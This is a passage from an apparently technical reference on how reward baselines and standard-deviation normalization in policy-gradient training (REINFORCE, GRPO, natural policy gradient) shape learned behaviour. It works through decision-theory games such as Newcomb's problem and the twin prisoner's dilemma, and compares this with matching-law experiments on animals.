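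The same formula holds for any two reward values, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes both the level and the scale. It therefore applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma when every sample plays the whole group. The size of the defectors' advantage no longer affects the update, only its direction, which cancels the extra push of 1/n that the contest created. As a result, training also penalizes the helpful act from the table as strongly as it penalizes cooperation. In a group of 16 that splits evenly, the update against the helpful act is 0.008 in log-odds without dividing by the standard deviation and 0.5 with it, about 60 times larger.

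The division also makes a policy leave a near-certain choice faster. When the policy cooperates 99% of the time and groups are very large, the division makes the average step towards defection about ten times larger. With groups of 16, the factor is only about 3.5, because 85% of the groups contain no defector and produce no update.

Training usually uses many prompts at once, and each prompt has its own standard deviation. Suppose that on one prompt all 16 samples complete a task and earn 1, but four of them earn 0.02 more by defecting against another agent. The average is 1.005, so the defectors' advantage is 0.015. The standard deviation is only 0.0087, and dividing by it raises their advantage to 1.73. On another prompt, four of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are right:

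| Prompt | Advantage of the four best samples, mean only | After dividing by the prompt's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Four samples gain 0.02 by defecting | 0.015 | 1.73 |
| Four samples solve the problem | 0.75 | 1.73 |

Without the division, the mathematics problem counts 50 times as much as the small gain from defecting, and the rest of training might outweigh the incentive to defect. The division makes that incentive as strong as the incentive to get the right answer.

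Developers have met this problem in other settings. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that groups with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 can receive similar advantages, even though the quality gap is ten times larger in the first. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language model agents that received extra rewards at each step, scaled by a coefficient meant to keep them small. These rewards mostly cancelled over an episode, which should have limited their influence. But training divided by the spread of the rewards at single steps, which removed the effect of the coefficient. Advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction.

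Dividing by the standard deviation scales the noise along with the signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when part of the reward is random, this makes updates disproportionately noisy for prompts whose rewards vary little. If every action is equally good and the grader makes small random errors, the division turns those errors into advantages as large as those from real differences between actions.

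### Groups that share a random event

Dividing by the standard deviation can even reverse the direction of training on a single prompt if all the samples in a group are scored against the same random outcome. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied this in forecasting, where the model predicts the probability of an event and training scores the whole group of predictions against whether it happened. Subtracting the group average doesn't add bias, but dividing by the standard deviation adds one that depends on the policy, and models trained this way became overconfident.

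A small example shows why. Suppose that the event happens 80% of the time, some samples predict 80% and others predict 100%, and the penalty is the squared error:

| Outcome | Penalty for predicting 80% | Penalty for predicting 100% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens (80% of groups) | 0.04 | 0 |
| It doesn't happen (20% of groups) | 0.64 | 1 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the lower average penalty, but the overconfident forecast wins by a small margin in four groups out of five and loses by a large one in the fifth. The division makes these margins equal, so training favours the forecast that wins more often.

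The same thing could happen in a game against a copy. In the Coordination Game described earlier, two copies earn 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 otherwise. If the policy plays a with probability 0.4, playing a earns 0.8 on average and playing b earns 0.6, so REINFORCE moves towards a, the better of the two stable outcomes.

To save computing time, a developer might run the other copy once and score the whole group against its action. Subtracting the group average is still valid and removes some of the noise from the copy's choice. But a wins only in the 40% of groups where the copy plays a, and b wins in the other 60%, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update favour b. A run that follows this update ends with both copies playing b and earning 1 each, whereas without the division they would have earned 2 each. The division moves the tipping point between the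 two outcomes from p = 1/3 to p = 1/2.

Neither CDT nor EDT recommends choosing the act that wins most often regardless of the margin. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this problem because it scales groups with large and small margins by the same factor.

### What the ablations found

Researchers disagree about how much the division matters in practice. Most of the ablations, which train the same model with and without the division, use mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

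For such rewards, Bay and Yearick calculated which problems the division shifts training toward. They used the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model on 215,608 problems, each attempted 64 times. With very large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

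The shift helped in that simulation, where success on the hardest quarter of the prompts rose to 99% with the division and to 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning on one prompt could not help or harm another, whereas in a language model it can.

A related technique, DAPO's dynamic sampling, discards unanimous groups and draws new ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. With groups of two and a 90% success rate, every remaining group has one right answer and one wrong one. The right answer's advantage is then always 0.5, although its reward is only 0.1 above the policy's average. For a policy that cooperates with its twin 99% of the time, dynamic sampling with groups of 16 would make the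 push towards defection almost seven times stronger, because every group it kept would contain a defector.

Experiments on real language models mostly found small differences for right-or-wrong rewards:

- *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by a minibatch's, and not dividing at all. Neither test performance nor the growth in answer length differed significantly.
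- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared group-level, batch-level and no division, and adopted the batch-level version as marginally better.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems. Removing the standard deviation made training more stable on the easy problems, where nearly all answers soon earned the same reward. It made little difference on the hard ones. The most robust combination was the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation.

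One exception comes from *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy of 85% without normalization and 60% with it. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 84% without normalization and 86% with it, so the larger model did not show the same harm.

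The evidence against the division is more consistent when rewards are graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* replaced it with multiplication by a fixed factor of 6, and the reward rose faster and peaked higher. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers and gives partial credit for progress, omits the division because it amplifies noise when nearly all of the 16 attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

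Rewards in interactions with other agents are likely to be graded too. Prices, delays and shares of a resource take many values, and the gain from exploiting someone may be small compared with the reward for finishing the task. The mathematics ablations therefore provide little evidence about the case in which the division could matter most for cooperation. Batch-level division would keep the gain from exploitation small relative to the task reward. If half the prompts in a batch were like the defection example and half like the mathematics example, defectors would get an advantage of 0.03 and right answers 1.54, which preserves the ratio of 50 to 1.

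### Separate statistics for each agent

Teams of models raise the further question of whose rewards the mean and standard deviation should describe. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied teams in which each member has a different job and is active at different times. Ordinary GRPO uses one mean, μ, and one standard deviation, σ, for everyone. Feng and colleagues showed that the typical squared size of agent k's updates is then roughly proportional to

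(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ describe the rewards at the steps when agent k was active. Suppose 90% of the team's attempts succeed, but the search agent is mostly called in attempts that go badly, so that only 10% of its steps belong to successful ones. The factor is then (0.09 + 0.64)/0.09, or about 8. Giving each agent its own mean and standard deviation brings it back to 1.

They tested this on a team that answers questions by searching for documents. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. In the version where each agent was a separate 7-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy over 16 attempts was:

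| Mean | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole team | Whole team | 28.0% |
| Each agent | Whole team | 39.1% |
| Whole team | Each agent | 42.9% |
| Each agent | Each agent | 43.8% |

This was their most dramatic result. In the other three search set-ups, which used smaller models or shared weights, separate statistics added between 1 and 2.4 percentage points. A single model trained with ordinary GRPO reached 42.1% on the same questions. Most of the method's average gain on search therefore comes from fixing one run that had gone wrong.

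In that run, the team trained with ordinary GRPO had learned to stop calling the search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to unusually large updates. Replacing only the team's mean with each agent's own mean raised accuracy by 11 points, even though the change mainly swaps one baseline for another and should have little effect on the average update.

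## Can a baseline change where training ends when the average update is the same?

A baseline can change where training ends because each update affects which actions the policy samples next. Two baselines with the same average update, and even the same variance, can therefore lead to different policies. In Newcomb's problem, some methods that use no baseline can settle on one-boxing by luck. They can settle on two-boxing in the same way, so the cause is a loss of exploration and not policy-level reasoning. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

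### Equal variance, different outcomes

Chung and colleagues studied this mainly in bandits, which are problems with a single situation. To keep the noise equal, they compared baselines the same distance above and below the minimum-variance baseline, b*. In one experiment, three actions always gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with an 88% chance of choosing the worst action and less than a 1% chance of choosing the best.

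Each baseline was tested in 15 training runs. With b* − 0.5, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the action with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with b* also settled on that action. With b* + 0.5, every run reached the best action. So did every run that used the policy's average reward (the "value baseline"), although progress could be slow.

The sign of the advantage explains the difference. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training raises the probability of whatever action the policy sampled, even if it was a poor choice. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so training lowers the probability of the sampled action and the policy tries the others more often. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal.

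### Two actions and natural policy gradient

These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a policy with a separate adjustable number for each action, sampling action a changes that action's number by

α(R − b)/π(a),

where α is the step size, and leaves the other numbers alone. Dividing by π(a) compensates for how seldom the policy samples rare actions. With exact gradients, this method converges much faster than REINFORCE. With sampled gradients, it can fail.

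Chung and colleagues demonstrated the failure using two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a constant baseline of −1. The worse action then has an advantage of +1, so its probability rises every time the policy samples it. In 100 training runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest. They proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the policy has some chance of choosing the worse action forever.

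Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this because sampling either action then makes the better one more likely. The better action has a positive advantage, so sampling it raises its probability, while the worse action has a negative advantage, so sampling it lowers its probability.

They also proved what happens when the baseline is b* + ε:

| ε | Result with two actions |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | The policy may converge to the worse action |
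| Between −1 and 1 | The policy converges to the better action |
| 1 or more | The policy gets arbitrarily close to the better action, but may not stay there |

Baselines with ε = −1.5 and ε = +1.5 give the gradient estimate the same variance, but only the first can make the policy converge to the worse action.

### When the least noisy baseline fails

With three actions, training can settle on a suboptimal action even with the minimum-variance baseline. Chung and colleagues proved this for payoffs of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from equal probabilities. The baseline is then about 0.57, so the second action has a positive advantage and becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it. As that action comes to dominate, its score shrinks and it gets less weight in the baseline, which falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two payoffs. The second action's advantage therefore grows. With some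 probability, the policy samples only that action from then on.

With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates have higher variance, but training always ends at the best action. Only the best action then has a positive advantage, so every sample makes it more likely relative to the others. Chung and colleagues conclude that whether the baseline is above the second-best reward matters more than how noisy the updates are.

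The effect was less consistent in tasks with many situations. In a grid of four rooms, an agent could reach goals worth 0.3 or 0.6 in neighbouring rooms, or a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. With natural policy gradient, lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner, and with the lowest baseline the agent could not reach any goal. With REINFORCE, equal shifts above and below b* made little difference. When Chung and colleagues scaled the shifts to the size of the advantages, the higher baselines kept the policy more random but reduced its reward.

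### How quickly a policy commits

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced the committal rate as a measure of this behaviour. If a policy samples the same action at every step, and the total probability of the other actions then shrinks like 1/t^κ after t steps, the committal rate is κ.

The critical committal rate is 1. If the other actions have probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the chance of not sampling any of them in the first t steps is also 1/(t + 1), which falls to zero. If they have probability 1/(t + 1)², the chance of never sampling them is one-half. Mei and colleagues proved that a method can be certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every action except the best one.

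REINFORCE has a rate of 1 when rewards are positive. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, because the probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially, so it can converge to any action, however poor. A low rate is necessary for converging to the best action, but not sufficient. For example, if the baseline is higher than every reward, natural policy gradient lowers the probability of whichever action it samples and never converges.

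*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that the value baseline reduces natural policy gradient's rate from infinity to 1. When one action dominates, the policy's average reward is close to that action's reward, so the action's advantage shrinks towards zero and further samples of it barely change the policy. In the three-action example, the value baseline would rise towards 0.7 as the second action took over, while the minimum-variance baseline would fall.

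The paper proves that natural policy gradient with the value baseline and suitable step sizes always converges to an optimal policy, both in bandits and in tasks with finitely many states and actions. Lower variance can't explain this, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline.

Convergence may still take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with an 88% chance of choosing an action worth 0.95, while the best action was worth 0.97. The policy took about 8 million steps to move away from the inferior action.

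### One-boxing by luck

These proofs assume that rewards do not depend on the policy, but the same mechanism can operate in Newcomb's problem, where they do. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p, where p is the probability of one-boxing. Under natural policy gradient without a baseline, each one-boxing sample raises the log-odds of one-boxing by α × 10p/p = 10α, and each two-boxing sample lowers them by α(5 + 10p)/(1 − p).

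The value baseline is 5 + 5p. The table compares the changes in log-odds at a step size of 0.1:

| p | One-boxing sample, no baseline | Two-boxing sample, no baseline | One-boxing sample, value baseline | Two-boxing sample, value baseline | Average change, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1 | −14 | −0.06 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | +1 | −149 | −0.005 | −49.5 | −0.5 |

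Without a baseline at p = 0.99, 99 samples in 100 favour one-boxing. The average still favours two-boxing because the remaining sample has an enormous effect, but a run may never draw that sample. If a run starts at p = 0.5 and one-boxes every time, its log-odds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chance that it one-boxes forever is the product of the corresponding probabilities:

0.5 × 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.98 × … ≈ 0.30.

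This assumes that each action receives its average reward. If the box is instead full or empty in each round, the chance is about 27%.

The chance depends heavily on the step size and the starting policy:

| Starting p | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 32% |

With the value baseline, every sample moves the policy toward two-boxing, except when the box is either full or empty in each round. In that case, one-boxing with a full box raises the log-odds of one-boxing, but by too little to prevent the policy from eventually sampling two-boxing.

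A fixed baseline can't make every sample favour two-boxing throughout training in Newcomb's problem. To do that, it would have to stay between the two actions' rewards. One number can do this in an ordinary two-action bandit, but in Newcomb's problem the rewards rise with p, the probability of one-boxing, from 0 and 5 at p = 0 to 10 and 15 at p = 1. A baseline of 7.5 works at p = 0.5, but near p = 1 it gives one-boxing an advantage of about 2.5, so a run there could still one-box forever. The value baseline works because it also rises with p.

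### Why this is not policy-level reasoning

Without a baseline, two-boxing can also lock in. Starting from p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, about 38% of runs two-box on every sample. Most of the runs that sample both actions early on also end in two-boxing, which brings the total to roughly 70%.

The problem is clearer with a third option that is worse than both one-boxing and two-boxing, such as a box that always holds 1. That option could also lock in because its reward is positive. If we subtracted 20 from every payoff, all the rewards would be negative, so each sample would make the chosen action less likely and no action could lock in. The subtraction would not change the recommended choice under CDT, EDT or policy-level reasoning.

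Which actions can lock in also depends on where the payoff scale has its zero in the twin prisoner's dilemma, though the game can look like an exception. With its usual payoffs, cooperation can lock in because two cooperators earn 1 each, while defectors earn 0 and so get no reinforcement. Adding 1 to every payoff lets defection lock in too, and subtracting 1 instead stops cooperation from locking in.

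Lock-in can keep a run at one-boxing because always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable. If a value-based learner stops trying some actions, Bell and colleagues' theorem requires only that its final policy be weakly ratifiable, so the theorem does not rule out one-boxing. Continued exploration would move the learner away from one-boxing, but a committal update stops the exploration, even though the learner tried both actions at the start of training.

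Chung and colleagues show that natural policy gradient converges to the best action in ordinary bandits with any bounded baseline, if a separate sampling policy keeps trying every action and training corrects for this with importance weights. The sampling policy's probability of choosing each action may shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t. The same method would lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing whatever the box contains on average.

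### Choosing between two stable outcomes

Noise can have a more lasting effect when there are several strongly ratifiable policies. In the Coordination Game, for example, two copies earn 2 each if both play a, 1 each if both play b, and nothing if they differ. If p is the probability of a, then a earns 2p on average and b earns 1 − p, so the average update favours a when p is above 1/3 and b when p is below it.

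Under natural policy gradient without a baseline, each sample of a raises its log-odds by 2α, and each sample of b lowers them by α. A few samples of b in a row can therefore carry a run across the dividing point. With the value baseline, if each action receives its average reward, every sample moves the policy away from 1/3, so it never crosses. At a step size of 0.1, the results are:

| Starting p | Ends at a, no baseline | Ends at a, value baseline |
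|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 0% |

The extra noise hurts at p = 0.4, where a quarter of the runs end at the worse outcome. It helps at p = 0.25, where the average update leads to the worse outcome but some runs avoid it.

Both outcomes here are strongly ratifiable, unlike one-boxing, so later exploration would not necessarily undo the result. Once both copies nearly always play b, playing a usually earns a copy nothing. Noise can determine whether the copies end up with 2 each or 1 each, even though 2 each ranks higher under CDT, EDT and policy-level reasoning.

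Smaller steps weaken the effect. With a step size of 0.01 and no baseline, about 99% of runs that start at p = 0.4 end at a. If rewards depend on the other copy's actual draw, runs with the value baseline can also cross the dividing point, because that baseline does not remove the noise from the draw.

### What changes under REINFORCE

Permanent lock-in depends on natural policy gradient dividing its updates by π(a), the probability of the chosen action. REINFORCE does not do this, so its updates shrink as an action becomes certain. Chung and colleagues proved that, with two actions and gradually decreasing step sizes, REINFORCE converges to the better action with any bounded baseline.

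Later work showed that the step size doesn't need to decrease. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved convergence to the best policy with a constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant step size, however large, without a baseline. Its theorem covers bandits with any finite number of actions if no two actions have the same average reward.

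The two-action argument should also apply to Newcomb's problem because two-boxing earns more than one-boxing by the same amount at every p. REINFORCE would then eventually learn to two-box, even without a baseline. The argument doesn't apply to the Coordination Game, where the better action depends on p. Noise can still determine the outcome there, although REINFORCE's steps are smaller. Without a baseline, more than 90% of runs end at *a* at p = 0.4 and a step size of 0.1.

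Eventual convergence may not matter in a run of limited length. In a simulation with four actions, *Small steps no more* found that all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a step size of 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still far from the best policy.

Newcomb's problem shows a similar delay. Suppose REINFORCE starts at p = 0.99 with a step size of 0.1 and draws one sample per step. Without a baseline, each one-boxing sample makes two-boxing a little less likely, and about one run in ten has not sampled two-boxing after 900 steps. With the value baseline, p hardly changes until two-boxing is sampled, and only about one run in 10,000 has not sampled it after 900 steps.

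### How far this applies to language models

Mei and colleagues note that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural policy gradient, and argue that this helps explain why PPO's results can vary so much between random seeds. But PPO normally subtracts a critic's estimate, which reduces commitment if the estimate stays accurate as the policy changes. GRPO's group average prevents the simplest kind of lock-in. If every sample in a group one-boxes and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy does not change.

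Some developers now choose baselines for reasons other than variance. *CoRPO* adopts the view that baselines mainly control how aggressive updates are. Its baseline is the group's average reward or a minimum acceptable reward, whichever is higher. As *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains, this prevents training from reinforcing a failed answer just because the rest of the group did worse. The minimum serves much the same purpose as Chung and colleagues' baseline between the best and second-best rewards.

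In practice, a baseline may also change the average update, so its separate effect on exploration is hard to isolate. Language model training often limits the importance weights that correct for outdated samples. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that adding a constant to every reward can change the average update when these weights are limited.

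In the earlier example of outdated samples, the old policy cooperated with its twin 90% of the time and the current one cooperates 80% of the time, so the full weight on defection is 2. With full weights, the average update to the log-odds of cooperating is −0.16 with or without a baseline of 0.9. If training caps the weight on defection at 1.2, the average update is −0.04 without the baseline and −0.10 with it.

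In Chung and colleagues' experiments, higher baselines kept the policy more random. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that when the weights are limited, a positive baseline can have the opposite effect and make the policy more deterministic.

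## What do animal experiments show about learning with a subtracted average?

Animals that choose repeatedly between sources of food or water tend to divide their choices so that each source pays the same per choice, even when another division would pay more. One explanation is that their brains subtract an average from a learning signal, much as a policy gradient subtracts a baseline. But REINFORCE behaves the same way without a baseline, because its score already has an average of zero. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

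### Rewards that depend on past choices

Many of these experiments use a baited schedule, also called a concurrent variable-interval schedule. Before each trial, each empty option receives a reward with a set probability, and the reward stays there until the animal chooses that option. The longer the animal goes without choosing an option, the more likely that option is to hold a reward, so choosing an option more often lowers its average reward per choice.

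In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated the matching law, under which the share of an animal's choices that go to an option equals the share of its rewards that come from that option. With two feeders, an animal that makes 80% of its choices at one gets 80% of its food there, so both feeders yield the same amount of food per choice on average. *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (2026) ranks the law among the most robust regularities in research on choice.

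This is the condition for weak ratifiability. A policy that follows the matching law is also strongly ratifiable if it uses every option, but an animal that always picks the same option follows the law trivially.

Matching is often a good policy on baited schedules. Suppose that on each trial one feeder, if empty, receives a reward with probability 0.4, and the other with probability 0.1. An animal that matches picks the richer feeder 86% of the time and earns 0.44 rewards per choice, compared with 0.40 for always picking the richer one. No other policy that draws each choice independently does better. A fixed rotation of six visits to the richer feeder and one to the poorer earns slightly more, 0.45. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* (2016) also notes that a fixed sequence is optimal on such schedules, and that matching is the best only among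 probabilistic policies.

Other schedules make matching costly. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, show that diminishing returns are not enough to make it optimal, because the way resources replenish also matters. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, give a simple example in which the chance of a reward depends on the current choice and the previous one:

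| Previous choice | Chance of reward for option 1 | Chance of reward for option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

If p is the probability of choosing option 1, that option pays 1 − p on average and option 2 pays 0.4 − 0.2p. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.75, where the animal earns 0.25 per choice. The best policy that makes each choice independently has p = 0.25 and earns 0.45 per choice, while strict alternation earns 0.6.

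### Why learners end in matching

Sakai and Fukai proved that a learner that tries to maximize reward, but ignores how its past choices affect present rewards, can settle only on matching. The argument has three steps:

1. As in any policy-responsive environment, a small change in the policy affects the average reward in two ways: the choice probabilities shift, and the pay of each option shifts in response. At a maximum, the two effects cancel.
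2. A learner that ignores the effect of its past choices leaves out the shift in pay. It stops when the changes in probability, each multiplied by the option's current pay, add up to zero.
3. Since the changes in probability themselves add up to zero, a learner that can otherwise change them in any direction stops only when all the options in use pay the same, which is the matching law.

REINFORCE omits the environment-response term. In the example, the slope the learner follows is zero at p = 0.75, but the true slope of average reward is −0.8, so choosing option 1 less often would increase the average reward.

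The theorem does not depend on a particular algorithm or schedule. In simulations of the example, Sakai and Fukai found that four learning rules produced matching, including an actor-critic, which combines a policy gradient with a learned value estimate. Q-learning did not. When it strongly preferred the option with the higher estimate, it ended up choosing only option 2, which earns 0.4, more than matching earns. Choosing option 1 at that point would have earned 1, so this policy is only weakly ratifiable, like always one-boxing.

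A learner with the right memory can avoid the loss in reward. If the situation it responds to includes its recent choices, the reward for each action in each situation no longer depends on the policy, so the learner's update leaves nothing out. Sakai and Fukai tested this in a task where rewards depended on the current choice and the previous two. The best pattern, two choices of one option followed by two of the other, yields a reward of 0.9 per choice. An actor-critic that received both previous choices as input reached this maximum. When it received only one or neither, it got less reward than the best policy available with that information.

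In many practical situations, matching earns almost as much as the optimal policy, according to *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008).

### Subtracting the mean of reward or of neural activity

How might a brain come to match? Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, analysed a rule for changing the strength W of a synapse, a connection between neurons:

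change in W = η × (R − αE[R]) × (N − βE[N]).

Here R is the reward, N is the activity of the neurons that feed the synapse, E[·] is an average and η is the learning rate. α and β are the fractions of each average that the synapse subtracts. If either fraction is 1, the average change is proportional to the covariance of reward and activity, so the rule is called a covariance rule. One subtraction is enough because the average of R × (N − E[N]) is the covariance.

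Learning under a covariance rule stops when reward and activity are uncorrelated. The activity affects reward only through the animal's choice, so this happens when both options yield the same average reward. Loewenstein and Seung (2006) proved that matching follows from such rules in general, in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*.

If both subtractions are incomplete, the average change includes an extra term, (1 − α)(1 − β)E[R]E[N], which strengthens the synapse whatever the animal chooses. In one of Loewenstein's simulations, with α = 0, lowering β from 1 to 0.9 made a synapse grow without limit. When he added saturation, which real synapses show, the growth stopped, but the extra term still moved the synapses for the two options towards equal strength. This made choices closer to 50:50 than the matching law predicts, a pattern called undermatching that animals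 often show to a slight degree.

Small errors in the amount subtracted do little harm to behaviour. Subtracting 90% of each average leaves an extra term 1% as large as it would be with neither subtracted. Subtracting too much also causes undermatching.

In REINFORCE, the score takes the place of N − E[N]. The score averages zero, so β is already 1, and α, which sets the baseline, doesn't affect the average update. Seung's (2004) lecture note, *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum*, shows that even without a baseline, REINFORCE ends in matching if it credits each reward only to the current choice.

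*Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* (Loewenstein, 2010) describes a model brain in which the correspondence is especially close. Neurons for an option fire strongly when that option is chosen and weakly when it isn't, so subtracting their average activity gives a multiple of the score. The paper also shows that a synapse can subtract the previous trial's activity instead. This is noisier but still correct on average, provided the previous choice has little effect on the current reward.

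The outcome does depend on how far back the learner assigns credit. Seung considers an eligibility trace, a running total of recent scores that lets a reward also reinforce earlier choices. In Sakai and Fukai's two-choice example, crediting just one earlier choice adds the missing −0.8 at the matching point, and the learner moves to p = 0.25, the best independent policy. In general, long traces lead towards maximizing but make the updates noisier. Shortening the trace reduces noise and speeds up early learning, but it makes the final policy worse. Unlike subtracting a baseline, shortening the trace changes the average update.

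### The fruit fly experiment

*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in fruit flies. Each fly started alone in one arm of a Y-shaped arena, with a different odour in each of the other two. When it reached the end of an arm, a pulse of red light could activate its sugar-sensing neurons as a reward. Eighteen flies each made three blocks of 80 choices on a baited schedule whose reward probabilities changed between blocks.

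The flies chose each option roughly in proportion to the rewards they got from it, with slight undermatching. They took 15 to 20 trials to adjust to a new block, and their choices depended on many past rewards. A simple strategy of staying after a reward and switching after a failure did not fit the data.

The researchers then modelled the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that links odours to rewards. Learning rules that subtracted the expected reward, the expected odour signal or both produced matching. With a rule that subtracted neither, the model chose the two odours about equally often, however the rewards were divided. Under this rule, synapses could change in only one direction, so those for both odours eventually reached the same limit.

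To test this in living flies, the researchers bypassed the sugar neurons and activated reward-signalling dopamine neurons directly. Every reward then produced the same signal, however much reward the fly expected. The model without subtraction predicted that flies would choose the better odour about 75% of the time when only that odour paid, and about 50% of the time when the baiting probabilities were 80% and 20%. The flies' choices levelled off close to the predicted figure in each case. In the three-block task, 26 flies rewarded this way matched much less than the original group.

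Weaker stimulation is an unlikely explanation, because both kinds of reward produced similar learning in a different arena. The evidence for the exact rule is less direct, because Rajagopalan and colleagues reached it by ruling out simple alternatives. The rule without subtraction fit some of the original 18 flies better, and those flies tended to undermatch more. Recordings from mice are broadly consistent with subtraction. In *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) found that dopamine signals reward relative to expectation during foraging.

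Removing the baseline from REINFORCE should not stop it from matching, because its score is measured relative to its own average. Removing the expected reward had a large effect in flies because, on the researchers' account, the odour signal is not measured this way.

The flies without a reward expectation moved towards choosing each option equally often, not towards the best policy. Equal choice can earn more or less than matching. In Sakai and Fukai's example, it earns an average reward of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for matching. On the baited schedule with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, it earns 0.38, compared with 0.44 for matching.

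### When animals do better than matching

Undermatching can also be useful. Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019), in *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, studied two monkeys that chose between coloured targets on a baited schedule. The better colour was rewarded up to eight times as often as the other, and the ratio changed without warning about every 100 trials. The slope relating choices to rewards was 0.1 to 0.4 below 1, the value for perfect matching. The monkeys collected a larger share of the available rewards when they undermatched more, although this correlation was weak in one of them.

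The proposed explanation is that the monkeys learned at several speeds at once. Fast learning tracks each change but is noisy, because it relies on a few recent rewards. Slow learning averages over many blocks, across which the two colours give about the same reward, so it pulls choices towards 50:50 but makes them steadier. In simulations, a mixture of the two collected the most reward. Iigaya and colleagues also found that past imbalances in reward influenced the monkeys' colour preferences across sessions, and that this influence lasted longer in periods when the monkeys undermatched more and collected more reward. On this account, the monkeys benefited from estimating a changing environment more accurately, and didn't have to work out how their own choices affected later rewards.

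Animals can also appear to match for unrelated reasons. Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, gave two monkeys a task in which rewards did not depend on past choices. When one target's average reward was 1.5 times the other's, the monkeys chose it 60.0% and 61.6% of the time, almost exactly in proportion to the reward sizes. Choosing it more often would have earned them more. The theorem can't explain this, because past choices had no effect for the monkeys to ignore, and the two targets gave different average rewards per choice. Kubanek and Snyder suggest that noise in the brain makes it demanding to compare values more sharply.

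### Where the analogy fails

In a baited schedule, past choices causally affect later rewards. An agent that followed CDT and understood the schedule would account for this effect, so it would alternate in Sakai and Fukai's example instead of matching. In Newcomb's problem with a policy-reading predictor, CDT recommends two-boxing, which is also what REINFORCE learns. REINFORCE leaves out the environment's response in both cases, but the resulting policy agrees with CDT only in Newcomb's problem.

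Remembering past choices, or crediting rewards to them, can correct the error on a schedule that responds to those choices. In Newcomb's problem, the same remedies help if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, but not if it uses the policy directly.

Saturating synapses also have no direct counterpart in REINFORCE. The closest case is training on samples from an older policy, where the baseline does affect the average update. Without a baseline, positive rewards in that case pull the learner towards the older policy, whereas saturation pulls an animal towards choosing its options equally often.

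## What happened when language models were trained in such environments?

Language models that earn points by playing against copies of themselves learn to defect, as the theory predicts. In one experiment, this training also made a model more likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct decision theory, although its reward never depended on its opinions. Yet stronger models tend to favour CDT less than weaker ones.

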